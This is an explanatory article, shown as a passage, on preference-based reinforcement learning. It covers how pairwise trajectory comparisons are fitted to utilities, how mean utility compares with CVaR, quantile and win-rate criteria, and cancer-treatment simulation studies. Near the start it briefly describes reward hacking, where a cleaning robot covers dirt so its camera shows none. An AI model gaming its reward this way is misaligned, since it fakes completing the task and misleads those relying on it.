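# Preference-based reinforcement learning from pairwise trajectory comparisons, and why it maximises mean utility

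## What the learner is told and what it is asked to maximise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and observing the results. Usually, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each of the agent's actions, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) replaces the reward function with comparisons. The agent produces two complete courses of behaviour, a judge picks the better one, and the agent must learn to behave well from many such choices. When the judges are people, as in the training of language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

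Researchers turned to comparisons because reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties. An agent may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt can cover the dirt up. The reward also has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two functions are hard to balance. A designer may want the agent to avoid some event no matter what, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer must pick a finite penalty. And where several aims conflict, someone has to decide in advance how much of one to give up for another.

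### A course of treatment as a learning problem

The last two difficulties particularly affect medicine. *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) applied reinforcement learning to the choice of cancer treatment. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) reused that paper's simulated patient in one of the first experiments with preferences. The simulation is small enough to show every part of the setting.

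The *state* describes the situation the agent acts on. Here it is two numbers, the size of the tumour and the toxicity, which measures how ill the drug has made the patient. The *action* is the month's dose: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 of the maximum. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In this model, fixed equations determine the tumour size and toxicity, and only death is random. A patient who starts with a tumour of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5 and takes the full dose has a tumour of 0.975 and a toxicity of 1.25 a month later. On the lowest dose, the tumour grows to 2.055 and the toxicity drops to 0.17. The probability of death rises with the sum of the two numbers, and is about 13 per cent a month at the starting values.

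A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Full dose while the tumour exceeds 1, otherwise 0.4" is a policy. An *episode* is one run of the task, here six months of treatment or fewer if the patient dies, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. With four possible doses each month, there are 4,096 possible dose sequences over six months. Because transitions between states are uncertain, the same policy applied twice to the same patient can produce different trajectories. Each policy is therefore a lottery over trajectories, in which the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its starting state, the probabilities with which the policy chooses each action, and the transition probabilities along the way.

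To train an agent in the ordinary way, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had to supply a reward function. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that it used four threshold values and eight scores, that the original developers noticed these strongly influenced the results, and that the score for a patient's death was −60, "a rather arbitrary number". *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, which schedules three drugs at seven dose levels each, still uses weights that someone has to choose, one for the reward for shrinking the tumour and one for the penalty for toxicity above a clinical limit. A doctor may have no view on whether death should count as −60 or −600 but can easily say that a course of treatment the patient survives is better than one that ends in death.

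### One round, one bit

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes the exchange between learner and judge in its simplest form. In each round, the learner chooses two policies and runs each for one episode, producing two trajectories. The judge compares them, and the learner receives a 1 if the judge prefers the first or a 0 if the judge prefers the second. The learner then updates its estimates before the next round.

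Suppose two policies each treat a patient who starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. One policy starts with heavy doses and the other keeps to moderate ones. The first patient ends with a much smaller tumour after months of severe side effects, while the second has only mild side effects but a larger tumour. The judge prefers the first course, and the learner records a 1. The learner isn't told how much better the first course was or how the judge weighed side effects against tumour size. It also learns nothing directly about the two policies, since each could have produced a different trajectory. The shared starting condition matters because otherwise the judge's answer might reflect the healthier patient rather than the better treatment. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2017 that could handle comparisons between different starting conditions.

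In a variant used by Ni and Lai (2026) in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the learner runs one new trajectory per episode and the judge compares it with a fixed reference trajectory. For a language model, the trajectory is one complete response, and people compare two responses to the same prompt (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). In each case the learner still gets one bit per comparison. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places this among weaker kinds of feedback, because even a single score at the end of each episode gives the learner less information than a reward at every step, and a preference gives only noisy evidence about the difference between two such scores.

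A single bit comparing two whole trajectories does not show which steps were good, a difficulty known as the *credit assignment* problem. If a patient dies in the fifth month, the fifth dose may have been too strong, the toxicity may have built up over the first three months, or the treatment may have been sound and the patient unlucky. More comparisons narrow this down, but not completely. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain only the relative order of trajectories and do not single out one reward for each step. For example, if the judge looks only at totals and episodes have a fixed length, adding 1 to whatever the first month earns and subtracting 1 from whatever the second earns leaves every total unchanged, so the judge would give the same answers.

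The judge could instead compare single steps, for example by saying which of two doses is better for a patient in a given state. That makes the algorithm's work fairly simple, but Wirth and colleagues note that the judge must then foresee the long-run effects of each dose. With whole trajectories, the judge only compares outcomes, and the algorithm has to relate those outcomes to the choices that led to them. Most of the field has preferred to compare whole trajectories. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over possible step-by-step rewards and revises it as answers come in. Other methods score the trajectory as a whole and never divide the score among its steps.

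### From answers to utilities

To get from bits to a policy, most methods assume that the judge's answers depend on a hidden number. Each trajectory $\tau$ has a *trajectory utility* $U(\tau)$, which stands for how good the whole trajectory is, and the judge tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher utility. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns this tendency into a probability:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(\tau_1)-U(\tau_2))}} = \frac{e^{U(\tau_1)}}{e^{U(\tau_1)}+e^{U(\tau_2)}}$$

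The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $\tau_1$, and the middle expression is the logistic function of the utility gap. When the gap is 0, the judge is equally likely to prefer either trajectory. The probability rises to 0.73 at a gap of 1, 0.88 at 2, 0.98 at 4 and 0.99995 at 10. Beyond that, a larger gap hardly changes the judge's answers.

Only the gap between utilities enters the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every utility changes nothing. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark with simulated judges in which a factor β multiplies the gap before it enters the formula. The higher β is, the more consistent the judge. Doubling β has exactly the same effect on the answers as doubling every utility, so the model fixes β at 1, which in effect makes the judge's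 inconsistency the unit of measurement.

The learner uses the formula to fit the utilities by ordinary statistics, adjusting a *reward model*, usually a neural network that predicts $U$, to make the answers it has received as probable as possible. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) gives the standard loss, which for a clear-cut answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If the model predicts a utility gap of 2 and the judge prefers the trajectory it rated higher, the loss is 0.13. If the judge prefers the other trajectory, the loss is 2.13, and fitting pulls the two utilities closer together.

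According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most PbRL methods closely follow the assumption that people favour the higher total reward, and add only ways of asking fewer questions or of training the policy better. The assumption is not obviously true. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on a 2022 finding that people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour are better predicted by how far each stretch falls short of the best available behaviour than by the sum of its rewards.

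### The average and the worst cases

Once every trajectory has a utility, the learner needs a rule for comparing policies, and a policy does not have one utility. It has a distribution of them, one for each trajectory that it might produce. Wirth and colleagues write down the usual rule, which is to choose the policy with the highest expected trajectory utility:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[U(\tau)]$$

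The learner is asked to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest mean utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all trajectories, each weighted by the probability that the policy produces it. This *mean-utility objective* is also called *risk-neutral* because it does not depend on how the utilities spread around their mean. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) observe in *RA-PbRL* that most work in both PbRL and RLHF optimises a mean of this kind, and they worry about language models whose responses are harmless on average but harm a minority of users.

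The mean leaves out how much utility varies between trajectories. Suppose a policy called "steady" always yields a trajectory with utility 5, while "bold" yields utility 7 with probability 0.9 and utility −5 with probability 0.1. Steady's mean utility is 5 and bold's is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−5) = 5.8, so a learner that maximises the mean chooses bold. The judge would also prefer bold in about 79 per cent of single comparisons. Nine times in ten, the comparison is 7 against 5, a gap of 2, and the judge prefers bold with probability 0.88. One time in ten, it is −5 against 5, and bold almost always loses.

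The most common alternative in this literature is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. CVaR at level α is the average utility over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Ni and Lai define it for a random utility $X$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{b}\left\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-X,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For each threshold $b$, the formula divides the expected shortfall below $b$ by α and subtracts the result from $b$. The threshold that maximises this value is the upper edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the maximum is the mean of the outcomes below that edge. At α = 1, the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the ordinary mean.

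For steady, CVaR is 5 at every level. For bold at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes is all bad, so CVaR is −5. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth is half bad outcomes and half good ones, so CVaR is the average of −5 and 7, which is 1. For α ≥ 0.1, bold's CVaR is 7 − 1.2/α, which reaches 5 at α = 0.6.

| Criterion | Steady | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.1 | 5 | −5 | steady |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 5 | 1 | steady |
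| CVaR at 0.6 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| Mean (CVaR at 1) | 5 | 5.8 | bold |

So the choice between the two policies depends on α, and a designer can't determine which α to use from the utilities alone. In a task with many steps, the designer must also choose whether to apply CVaR once to the utility of the whole trajectory (a static risk measure) or again at every step to the value of what follows (a nested one).

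A learner that maximises mean utility can still avoid risk. If the bad outcome had been assigned −15 instead of −5, the mean for bold would have been 4.8, and this learner would have chosen steady. A utility scale can reflect caution, which is how the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern accounts for people who dislike gambles. Whether averaging is sensible depends on where the −5 came from, and in PbRL it came from a curve fitted to answers about pairs of single outcomes.

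Fürnkranz and colleagues, founders of the field, described conventional reinforcement learning as making two reductions: it maps each trajectory to a number, then maps the distribution of those numbers to its expected value. They wanted to avoid the first, which also ruled out the second, because an expected value requires numbers. Five years later, Wirth and colleagues noted that in some settings preferences about high-risk trajectories might deserve the most weight, to prevent major accidents, but that every available method weighted all preferences equally. By then, most of the methods they surveyed fitted a utility, and the stated aim was to maximise its expected value.

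## 2011–2014: comparing policies by rank, without utilities

Fürnkranz and colleagues published a first version of their method in 2011 and the full framework in 2012. They began by objecting to the reward of −60 that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had assigned to a patient's death. *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) gives the rest of that reward function. A month without a tumour earns 15 points. The learner gains 5 points if toxicity has risen by less than a half and loses 5 if it has risen by more, and the same rule applies separately to tumour size.

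Any large enough penalty for death ranks a survivor above a patient who died. But when a learner averages over many patients, the size of the penalty determines how many months of the tumour-free bonus offset one death. A penalty of −60 offsets four months and −600 offsets forty, so changing the penalty may change which treatment comes out best. A designer who maps trajectories to numbers therefore has to pick a penalty, and comparing policies by expected value makes their ranking depend on that choice.

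Fürnkranz and colleagues assumed only that a judge can sometimes say that one trajectory is at least as good as another, and the learner gets no other feedback. They modelled this on chess, where commentators mark positions with symbols for "white is better" or "white has the upper hand". These symbols rank the positions without giving the share of games that white would win from each. The judge may also find two trajectories incomparable, for example when one patient ends with a smaller tumour but the other suffers less during treatment. The answers then form a *partial order*, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked.

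### Dominance between policies

Since each policy is a lottery over trajectories, ranking policies means ranking probability distributions. Where the order covers every pair of outcomes, *stochastic dominance* can do this without utilities. One distribution dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that outcome or something better. Fürnkranz and colleagues took an extension to partial orders from a 1987 paper by Massey. Write $\sigma^{\uparrow}$ for the set of all trajectories at least as good as $\sigma$. Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ if

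$$P_{\pi}(\sigma^{\uparrow}) \;\ge\; P_{\pi'}(\sigma^{\uparrow}) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \sigma$$

Their example has four outcomes. A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie in between but are incomparable with each other. One policy yields A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the other with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Set | Outcomes in it | First policy | Second policy |
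|---|---|---|---|
| At least A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| At least B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first policy is at least as likely as the second to reach each level, so it dominates. In this example, it also has the higher mean under any utilities that respect the order, so nobody needs to choose specific values.

Massey's definition allows several choices of which sets to check, and the choice matters for risk. Suppose one policy yields D or A with equal probability, while a second yields B or C with equal probability. Both reach "at least B" with probability 0.5 and "at least C" with probability 0.5, and the first is more likely to reach D. Under the rule above, the first policy dominates the second, even though the second always avoids the worst outcome, A. The first no longer dominates if one also checks the set "B, C or D",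 which it reaches half the time and the second always reaches.

Dominance does not rank most pairs of a safe and a risky policy. For example, between steady (always 5) and bold (usually 7, sometimes −5), bold is more likely to reach 7 and steady is more likely to reach at least 5, so neither dominates. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it. If these are the only two policies, both are optimal, and the designer still has to choose. Wirth and Fürnkranz list a stricter rule in a preliminary 2013 survey, which ranks one policy above another only if it always produces better trajectories. If every policy has some chance of taking every action, that rule ranks no policy above any other.

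### Policy iteration with preferences

To get an algorithm, Fürnkranz and colleagues moved from comparing whole policies to comparing single decisions. Their *preference-based approximate policy iteration* works as follows.

1. The algorithm starts with a random policy and a sample of states.
2. In each sampled state, it takes two of the available actions and tries out each one, following the current policy from then on. These trial runs are called *roll-outs*, and they require a simulator that can start from any state.
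3. It compares the resulting trajectories in pairs and counts how often each action led to the better one. If a sign test, which looks only at the number of wins on each side, finds a significant difference, the algorithm stores a training example of the form "in this state, the first action is better than the second".
4. From all the stored examples, it trains a *label ranker*, a model that puts the actions in order for any given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained one classifier for each pair of actions and let the classifiers vote. Four doses make six pairs, so the cancer task needs six classifiers.
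5. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state. The algorithm goes back to step 2 with this policy, and stops when the policy hardly changes or after a set number of rounds.

Step 3 does not use stochastic dominance. An action that often wins ranks above one that rarely wins, however bad its losses are. Fürnkranz and colleagues also leave open under what conditions such local preferences between actions produce a policy that is optimal overall.

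They first tried the method on two standard control tasks with numerical rewards and compared it with an older algorithm that stores an example only if one action significantly beats all the others. With nine possible actions, the older algorithm could use 27 per cent of the sampled states when balancing a pole on a cart, and 15 per cent when driving a car out of a valley. The preference-based version could use 78 and 54 per cent, because it needs only one clear difference between two actions. Its success rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of actions grew, whereas the older algorithm's fell. Because the preferences in these tests came from expected rewards, the results support ranking actions but are only weak evidence for giving up the mean.

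### The cancer study

In the second test, Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the reward function with a rule for comparing two simulated patients. A patient who survives ranks above one who dies, and two patients who both die are incomparable. If both survive, one course of treatment is at least as good as the other only if its highest toxicity during the six months and its final tumour size are both no greater. This last condition is *Pareto dominance*, and it leaves two survivors incomparable whenever one has the smaller final tumour and the other had the lower maximum toxicity.

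They trained on 1,000 simulated patients whose starting tumour size and toxicity were random values between 0 and 2. For each pair of doses in a state, the algorithm ran ten pairs of trajectories and applied the sign test at a significance level of 0.1. If all ten pairs are comparable, a dose needs eight wins to pass a one-sided test and nine to pass a two-sided one. Comparing six pairs of doses ten times each takes 60 comparisons per state in every round, which a programmed rule can supply easily but a doctor could not.

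Fürnkranz and colleagues then treated 200 new simulated patients with the learned policy, with each of the four fixed doses, and with doses picked at random. None of the six policies was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size, as one would expect when reducing one tends to increase the other. Assigning patients to the fixed doses by lottery could still outperform the random policy on both measures, but not the learned policy. The learned policy also had the best average rank for death rate, and they report that the differences were significant at the 0.05 level. They published the ranks but not the death rates. None of the competing policies had learned from the −60 reward, so the study could not show whether dropping that reward helped.

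### Counting wins

Busa-Fekete and colleagues made that comparison. They first described their method in a 2013 workshop paper, *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, and ranked whole policies directly. Policy $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ if its trajectories win more often than they lose:

$$\pi \succ \pi' \iff P(\tau \succ \tau') > P(\tau' \succ \tau), \qquad \tau \sim \pi,\; \tau' \sim \pi'$$

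The idea came from a property of *evolution strategies*, a family of methods for finding good policies. In each round, the program generates several policies with slightly different parameters, keeps the best few (three out of seven in the 2014 experiments), and generates the next batch around them. Selection depends only on which policies are best, so a ranking can replace the average reward without any other change to the search.

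To find the ranking, the program draws trajectories from each policy and compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of another. When two trajectories are incomparable, each policy gets half a win. The program stops comparing two policies once the confidence interval for the win rate no longer contains 50 per cent. A hundred trajectories from each policy give 10,000 pairs, but these pairs reuse the same 200 trajectories, and by the formula in the 2014 paper, the margin of error is 14 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Telling a win rate of 55 per cent from 50 per cent takes about four times as many trajectories as telling 60 per cent from 50 per cent.

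The 2013 paper gives death rates for simulated treatments of six and twelve months. Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave each learning method up to 5,000 training episodes, tested every policy on 300 patients, and repeated the training 100 times.

| Treatment policy | Died, six months | Died, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, ranking by wins | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference-based policy iteration | 25.9% | 69.5% |
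| Evolutionary search, ranking by mean reward | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA(λ), a standard reward-based method | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best fixed dose | 31.8% | 76.6% |
| Random doses | 35.5% | 78.5% |

The two evolutionary searches differ only in how they rank policies, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the ranking method. Ranking by wins lowered the death rate by 7.4 percentage points over six months but by only 1.3 over twelve. The paper gives no margin of error for these rates, so the smaller difference may be due to chance.

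In 2014, Busa-Fekete and colleagues repeated the experiment with a milder simulated disease. The two preference-based methods earned no more reward than fixed or random doses, yet more of their patients survived than under any other method. They took this as a sign that the reward function did not express the real objective. That is a fair reading, but it is evidence against this particular reward function, not against averaging. The comparison rule puts survival first, whereas the reward function lets 60 points of other benefits make up for a death. A heavier penalty for death might have removed the discrepancy between reward and survival while keeping the mean, but they did not report trying one.

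Counting wins has a weakness too, because it ignores the size of each win or loss. If the judge makes no errors, bold wins 90 per cent of comparisons, because it yields 7 against steady's 5 nine times in ten. If bold's bad outcome were −20 instead of −5, its mean would fall to 4.3, below steady's 5, and a learner that maximises the mean would switch to steady. Bold would still win 90 per cent of comparisons, even if the bad outcome were −20,000.

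This also undermines the priority on survival. Suppose one treatment keeps every patient alive, and another leaves nine patients in ten with a slightly smaller tumour and slightly lower toxicity but kills the tenth. The second treatment wins 90 per cent of comparisons, so the win rate favours it even though the judge would never prefer a dead patient to a living one. Replacing the average with a win rate does not by itself protect patients from rare disasters, and in this case an average with a large enough penalty for death does better.

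### Ordinal rewards and quantiles

Paul Weng, a co-author of the win-rate papers, had already worked on comparing policies using only an ordering of rewards. In *Markov decision processes with ordinal rewards* (2011), he assumed that a designer can rank the possible rewards, for example as levels of risk, but cannot give them numbers. He then compared policies by how their rewards measure up to a fixed reference point. The judge has to provide more information for this method than for pairwise comparisons. Wirth and colleagues point out that one can derive pairwise preferences from grades, but not grades from pairwise preferences alone.

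Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2017), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes*, ranked policies by a *quantile*. A policy's quantile at level α is the best outcome that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The quantile at α = 0.5 is the median, and at α = 0.05 the policy falls short of its quantile at most one time in twenty. Like the win rate, a quantile needs only an ordering of outcomes, but the designer can choose how much weight bad outcomes get by setting α.

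Ordinary reinforcement learning can find the policy with the best quantile. For a chosen target outcome, a trajectory gets a reward of 1 if it is at least as good as the target and 0 otherwise. The mean of this reward is the probability of reaching the target, so a standard algorithm can find the policy that maximises this probability. If the maximum is at least 1 − α, the search moves to a better target, and otherwise to a worse one. With 1,000 ranked outcomes, halving the range each time takes about ten rounds. The learner still maximises a mean, but the reward depends only on how the outcomes rank, so it doesn't require a utility scale.

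The criteria choose as follows between steady and bold, for two sizes of the bad outcome:

| Criterion | Bad outcome −5 | Bad outcome −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | bold (5.8 against 5) | steady (5 against 4.3) |
| Stochastic dominance | no choice | no choice |
| Win rate | bold | bold |
| Median | bold (7 against 5) | bold (7 against 5) |
| Quantile at 0.05 | steady (5 against −5) | steady (5 against −20) |

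A learner that maximises the quantile at 0.05 avoids the gamble without needing any utilities. But this quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If bold's bad outcome had a probability of 0.04, the quantile would be 7 and the learner would choose bold, however bad that outcome was. CVaR does depend on how bad the worst outcomes are, but it averages them, so it requires numerical utilities.

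### What ranking costs

Rank-based methods learn less from each comparison than methods that fit a utility, partly because some pairs are incomparable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that if a fraction $p$ of patients die, at least $p^2$ of all pairs consist of two dead patients and are therefore incomparable. At a death rate of 70 per cent, close to the rates for the year-long treatment, $p^2$ is about half.

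Later methods mostly did not allow "incomparable" as an answer, since a single utility ranks every pair. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows it again. The judge can prefer either trajectory, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. Each trajectory has a separate utility for each objective, such as speed and safety in driving, and the designer must know how many objectives there are. The learner can then infer from "incomparable" that the objectives conflict.

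Drago and colleagues set out conditions for a model of such a judge. If one trajectory is far better on every objective, the most likely answer should be to prefer it. If the utilities are equal, the most likely answer should be "equally good", and if each trajectory is far better on some objective, it should be "incomparable". They prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet these conditions and also have a loss that is convex in the utility differences. A convex loss, such as Bradley–Terry's, has no false minimum where a fitting procedure could get stuck. Roughly, the conditions rule out convexity because "incomparable" must be likely both when the first trajectory is much faster and less safe and when it is much slower and safer, while "equally good" must be most likely in between, where the utilities are equal. The loss of a neural-network reward model is not convex in the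 network's weights anyway, so the result matters most for theoretical guarantees.

Drago and colleagues extend Bradley–Terry by giving each of the four answers a score. The two preference answers score plus and minus half the sum of the utility differences, "equally good" has a constant score, and the score of "incomparable" rises with the spread of the differences across objectives. In an example with two objectives, the constant for "equally good" is 0.5, the sensitivity to spread is 1 and there is no general leaning towards "incomparable". If the first trajectory is better by 4 on both objectives, the judge prefers it with probability 0.95. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the judge answers "incomparable" with probability 0.99. Drago and colleagues leave the search for a policy to existing multi-objective methods, which usually work with the average of each objective,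 so their approach usually still relies on expected values even though it no longer gives each trajectory a single number.

Ranking by wins can also produce a cycle, even if the judge can compare every pair of trajectories. Suppose three policies each yield one of three utilities with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. No policy is best by wins, whereas a learner that uses the mean would rank all three equally because each has a mean of 5.

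Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided this with the Copeland rule from voting theory, which ranks each policy by how many others it beats. The rule always gives a ranking, possibly with ties, but the order of two policies can depend on which other policies are in the batch. They also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, some random mixture of policies loses to no other policy. This idea comes from game theory and became important again after 2019.

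The difficulty of reusing answers adds the most work for a human judge. Wirth and Fürnkranz observe that in preference-based policy iteration, each preference updates a single pair of actions in a single state, so the method needs a great many preferences. In the evolutionary search, a comparison shows which of two current policies won, but the next batch contains new policies with new trajectories, so the program has to start comparing again. This doesn't matter when a rule in a simulator supplies the answers, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledged that the judge might be a human expert and suggested training a model to answer some of the questions instead.

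In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag introduced preference-based learning independently of the first version by Fürnkranz and colleagues. They fitted a utility to the judge's answers, which let them score trajectories the judge had never seen. By 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz found that most algorithms in the young field relied on a utility function.

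## 2011–2017: fitting a utility and maximising its average

Fürnkranz and colleagues had objected to mapping trajectories to numbers and then averaging the numbers. Starting in the same year, other researchers brought both steps back, largely because they could collect only a few comparisons. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train robots that work in swarms. A designer may know what the whole swarm should achieve without knowing how each robot should behave, and so can't write a reward function for one robot or demonstrate the task. Simulating a swarm also takes a lot of computation, and is inaccurate because the robots differ slightly from one another. The learner therefore has to try out its policies on real robots while a person watches, and Akrour and colleagues allowed for between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings in total.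 With so few rankings, the learner has to generalise from each one to trajectories that the person has not seen.

### Ranking robot demonstrations

Akrour and colleagues got this from a description of each trajectory that needs no knowledge of the task. The robot records its sensor and motor readings at every step and groups similar readings into "sensorimotor states". A trajectory then becomes a vector $u$, which lists the fraction of time that the robot spent in each state, and its utility is the weighted sum $\langle w,u\rangle$. The learner finds the weights $w$ with a ranking support vector machine, which solves

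$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, u_i^{+}\rangle - \langle w, u_i^{-}\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

In comparison $i$, the judge preferred $u_i^{+}$ to $u_i^{-}$, so the utility of $u_i^{+}$ should be higher by at least 1. The variable $\xi_i$ measures how far the difference falls short of 1, $C$ sets the penalty for this shortfall, and the first term keeps the weights small.

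Suppose a robot has three states: driving freely, turning, and pressing against a wall. It spends fractions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its time in them in one trajectory and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in another, and the judge prefers the first. The smallest weights that make the first trajectory's utility 1 higher than the second's are 1.25, 0 and −1.25, which give utilities of 0.625 and −0.375 respectively. With the same weights, a third trajectory with fractions 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has a utility of 1, although the judge has never seen it.

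The robot improves its policy with an evolution strategy, scoring each variant by its utility plus a bonus for visiting states that differ from those in earlier demonstrations. Without the bonus, the robot would gain nothing by exploring, because a state that no demonstration has visited has a weight of zero. The robot shows the best variant to the judge, who ranks it against the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

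The 2011 method represented each policy by a single run. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) accounted for variation between runs by giving each policy a value, "naturally defined as the expectation" of the utility over its trajectories. They offered no further argument for using the expectation. Because the utility is linear in the time fractions, this value depends only on the average fraction of time that the policy spends in each state. A robot that spends a tenth of every run against a wall therefore gets the same value as one that spends all of every tenth run there and none of the others, provided that they divide the rest of their time the same way on average.

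The main advance in 2012 was a way to choose which trajectory to show the judge, who now compared each new one only with the best so far. Many weight vectors usually fit the judge's earlier answers. To score a candidate, the learner takes the higher of the candidate's utility and the current best's under each of these vectors, then averages the results. Suppose two weight vectors are equally plausible, and the current best has utility 1 under both. A candidate with utility 3 under one vector and −5 under the other scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2, while a candidate with utility 1.5 under both scores 1.5. The learner shows the first candidate, since it can keep the current best if the judge dislikes the new trajectory. This is sensible when a bad demonstration wastes only one comparison. Averaging over all plausible weights takes too long, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it by fitting the support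 vector machine twice, once for each answer the judge might give.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on the simulated cancer patient over twelve months, allowing any dose between 0 and the maximum. A programmed judge preferred the treatment that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. The learner needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration of the task, and about as many to learn to drive a car out of a valley. Preference-based policy iteration had used 60 comparisons for a single state. But the programmed judge never made a mistake, and Akrour and colleagues left the effect of wrong answers to later work. The rule they describe also leaves out survival, which came first in Fürnkranz and colleagues' comparison rule.

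### Inferring the policy that the judge has in mind

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers the trajectory that looks more like what that policy would do. They fitted no utility function. The judge compared two short trajectories that started from the same state. These lasted 10 or 20 steps in three of the four test tasks, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulation.

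For a possible target policy $\theta$, let $d(\xi,\theta)$ be the average distance between the trajectory $\xi$ and the trajectories that $\theta$ would produce from the same start. The distance adds up the differences between states and between actions, step by step. The probability that the judge prefers $\xi_1$ is

$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2\mid\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta)-d(\xi_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

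where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how often the judge errs. With $\sigma = 1$ and distances of 2 and 3, the judge prefers the closer trajectory with probability 0.84.

The learner begins with a prior distribution over policies and updates it after each answer, so that policies that explain the answers well become more probable. It can't compute the posterior exactly, so it draws a sample of policies from it. The learner then adopts the most probable policy in the sample, so the method has no separate step for improving the policy.

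Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. In the first, the learner draws two policies from the posterior and asks about them if they would behave differently enough from some starting state. In the second, it generates many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most, which takes about ten times as much computation. In the valley task, the learner learned as much from 50 questions chosen the second way as from more than 500 random ones. Choosing carefully hardly mattered in two other tasks. For example, a two-link robot learned to swing itself into a handstand from only 25 random questions.

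These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the programmed judge compared trajectories exactly as the learner assumed. A person would not measure distances between states, and Wirth and colleagues point out in their 2017 survey that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks. The approach does have an advantage where risk matters, because a learner that copies a judge's cautious target policy will be cautious too, without anyone having to assign a numerical penalty to accidents. However, the judge must already have in mind a way of doing the task, and the designers of robot swarms often do not.

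### From a utility to a reward for each state

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, returned to utilities but divided them among the states of a trajectory. Each state $s$ has a vector of features $\phi(s)$, its reward is $r(s)=\langle w,\phi(s)\rangle$, and the trajectory utility is

$$U(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t)$$

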